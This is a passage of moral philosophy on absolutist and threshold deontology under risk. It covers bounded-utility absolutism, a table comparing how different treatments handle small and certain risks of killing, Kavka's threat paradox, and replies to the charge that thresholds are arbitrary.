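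Absolutists can avoid that conclusion by limiting the value of everything else. *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (Lazar and Lee-Stronach 2019) uses orthodox expected utility theory to defend absolutism in cases of risk. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of this approach, saving lives is worth at most 100 in total, however many are saved, while killing an innocent person has a value of −1,000. The agent may therefore never knowingly kill one person to save others, but she may run a risk of up to 10 per cent of killing someone if she would save enough people.

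The approaches compare as follows for an agent who could save a million people, assuming a million lives are worth nearly 100 on the bounded scale.

| Treatment of the constraint | One-in-a-billion chance of killing | Certain killing |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical priority | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Filter that excludes only certain violations | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Limit of 10 per cent on the risk | Permitted | Forbidden |
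| Weight of 1,000 deaths | Permitted | Permitted |
| Killing at −1,000, saving lives at most 100 | Permitted | Forbidden |

The last treatment handles everyday risks well and keeps the prohibition, but it does not remove Kavka's paradox. A threat with a 1 per cent chance of leading to a killing has an expected disutility of 10, so it is worth making if it would save enough people. If the threat fails, carrying it out would mean a certain killing, with a disutility of 1,000, so the agent is not permitted to do it. She may also still be unable to form the intention to carry it out. The approach also has the general drawbacks of bounded utility, such as recklessness near the bottom of the scale.

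### Is any threshold arbitrary?

Threshold deontology is the view that constraints can be overridden when enough is at stake. *Deontology at the Threshold* (Alexander 2000) describes it as forbidding the killing or torture of one innocent person to save two or three, but permitting or even requiring it if enough people would be saved. Richard Arneson leaves open a similar position in *Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011), where he accuses Nozick of sliding from "to some extent" to "entirely". Rights may restrict what we can do for the sake of good consequences, yet be overridden when the consequences are serious enough.

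Alexander thinks that thresholds are arbitrary and that deontologists add them only to escape counterexamples. If the threshold is 1,000 lives, the sheriff may not kill an innocent man to save 999 people, but he may do so to save 1,000. The same objection applies to limits on risk, since nobody has explained why the limit should be 0.1 per cent instead of 0.2.

*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) replies that this depends on how one understands conflicts between obligations. If the more stringent obligation always prevails, the threshold is the point at which the duty to save people becomes more stringent than the duty not to kill, so nobody has to add it to the theory. One can also answer that the threshold is vague, just as it is vague how many hairs a man must lose to be bald. These are good replies to the complaint that no exact number is special, but they do not show even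 roughly where the threshold is. A fixed ratio is not a safe guide either, because at 1,000 to one, nobody would be permitted to kill ten million people even to save the other eight billion.

A threshold affects promises and threats differently. If the confessor's duty of silence gives way when enough lives are at stake, there is again a limit to the harm he must allow, but the visitor can foresee this and will not confess. If a leader may kill innocent people to save enough others, her threat to retaliate is still no more credible than a strict absolutist's, unless retaliating would save many others. This holds however low the threshold is, because once her threat has failed, the people she hoped to protect are already dead, and her enemy can work this out before he attacks.
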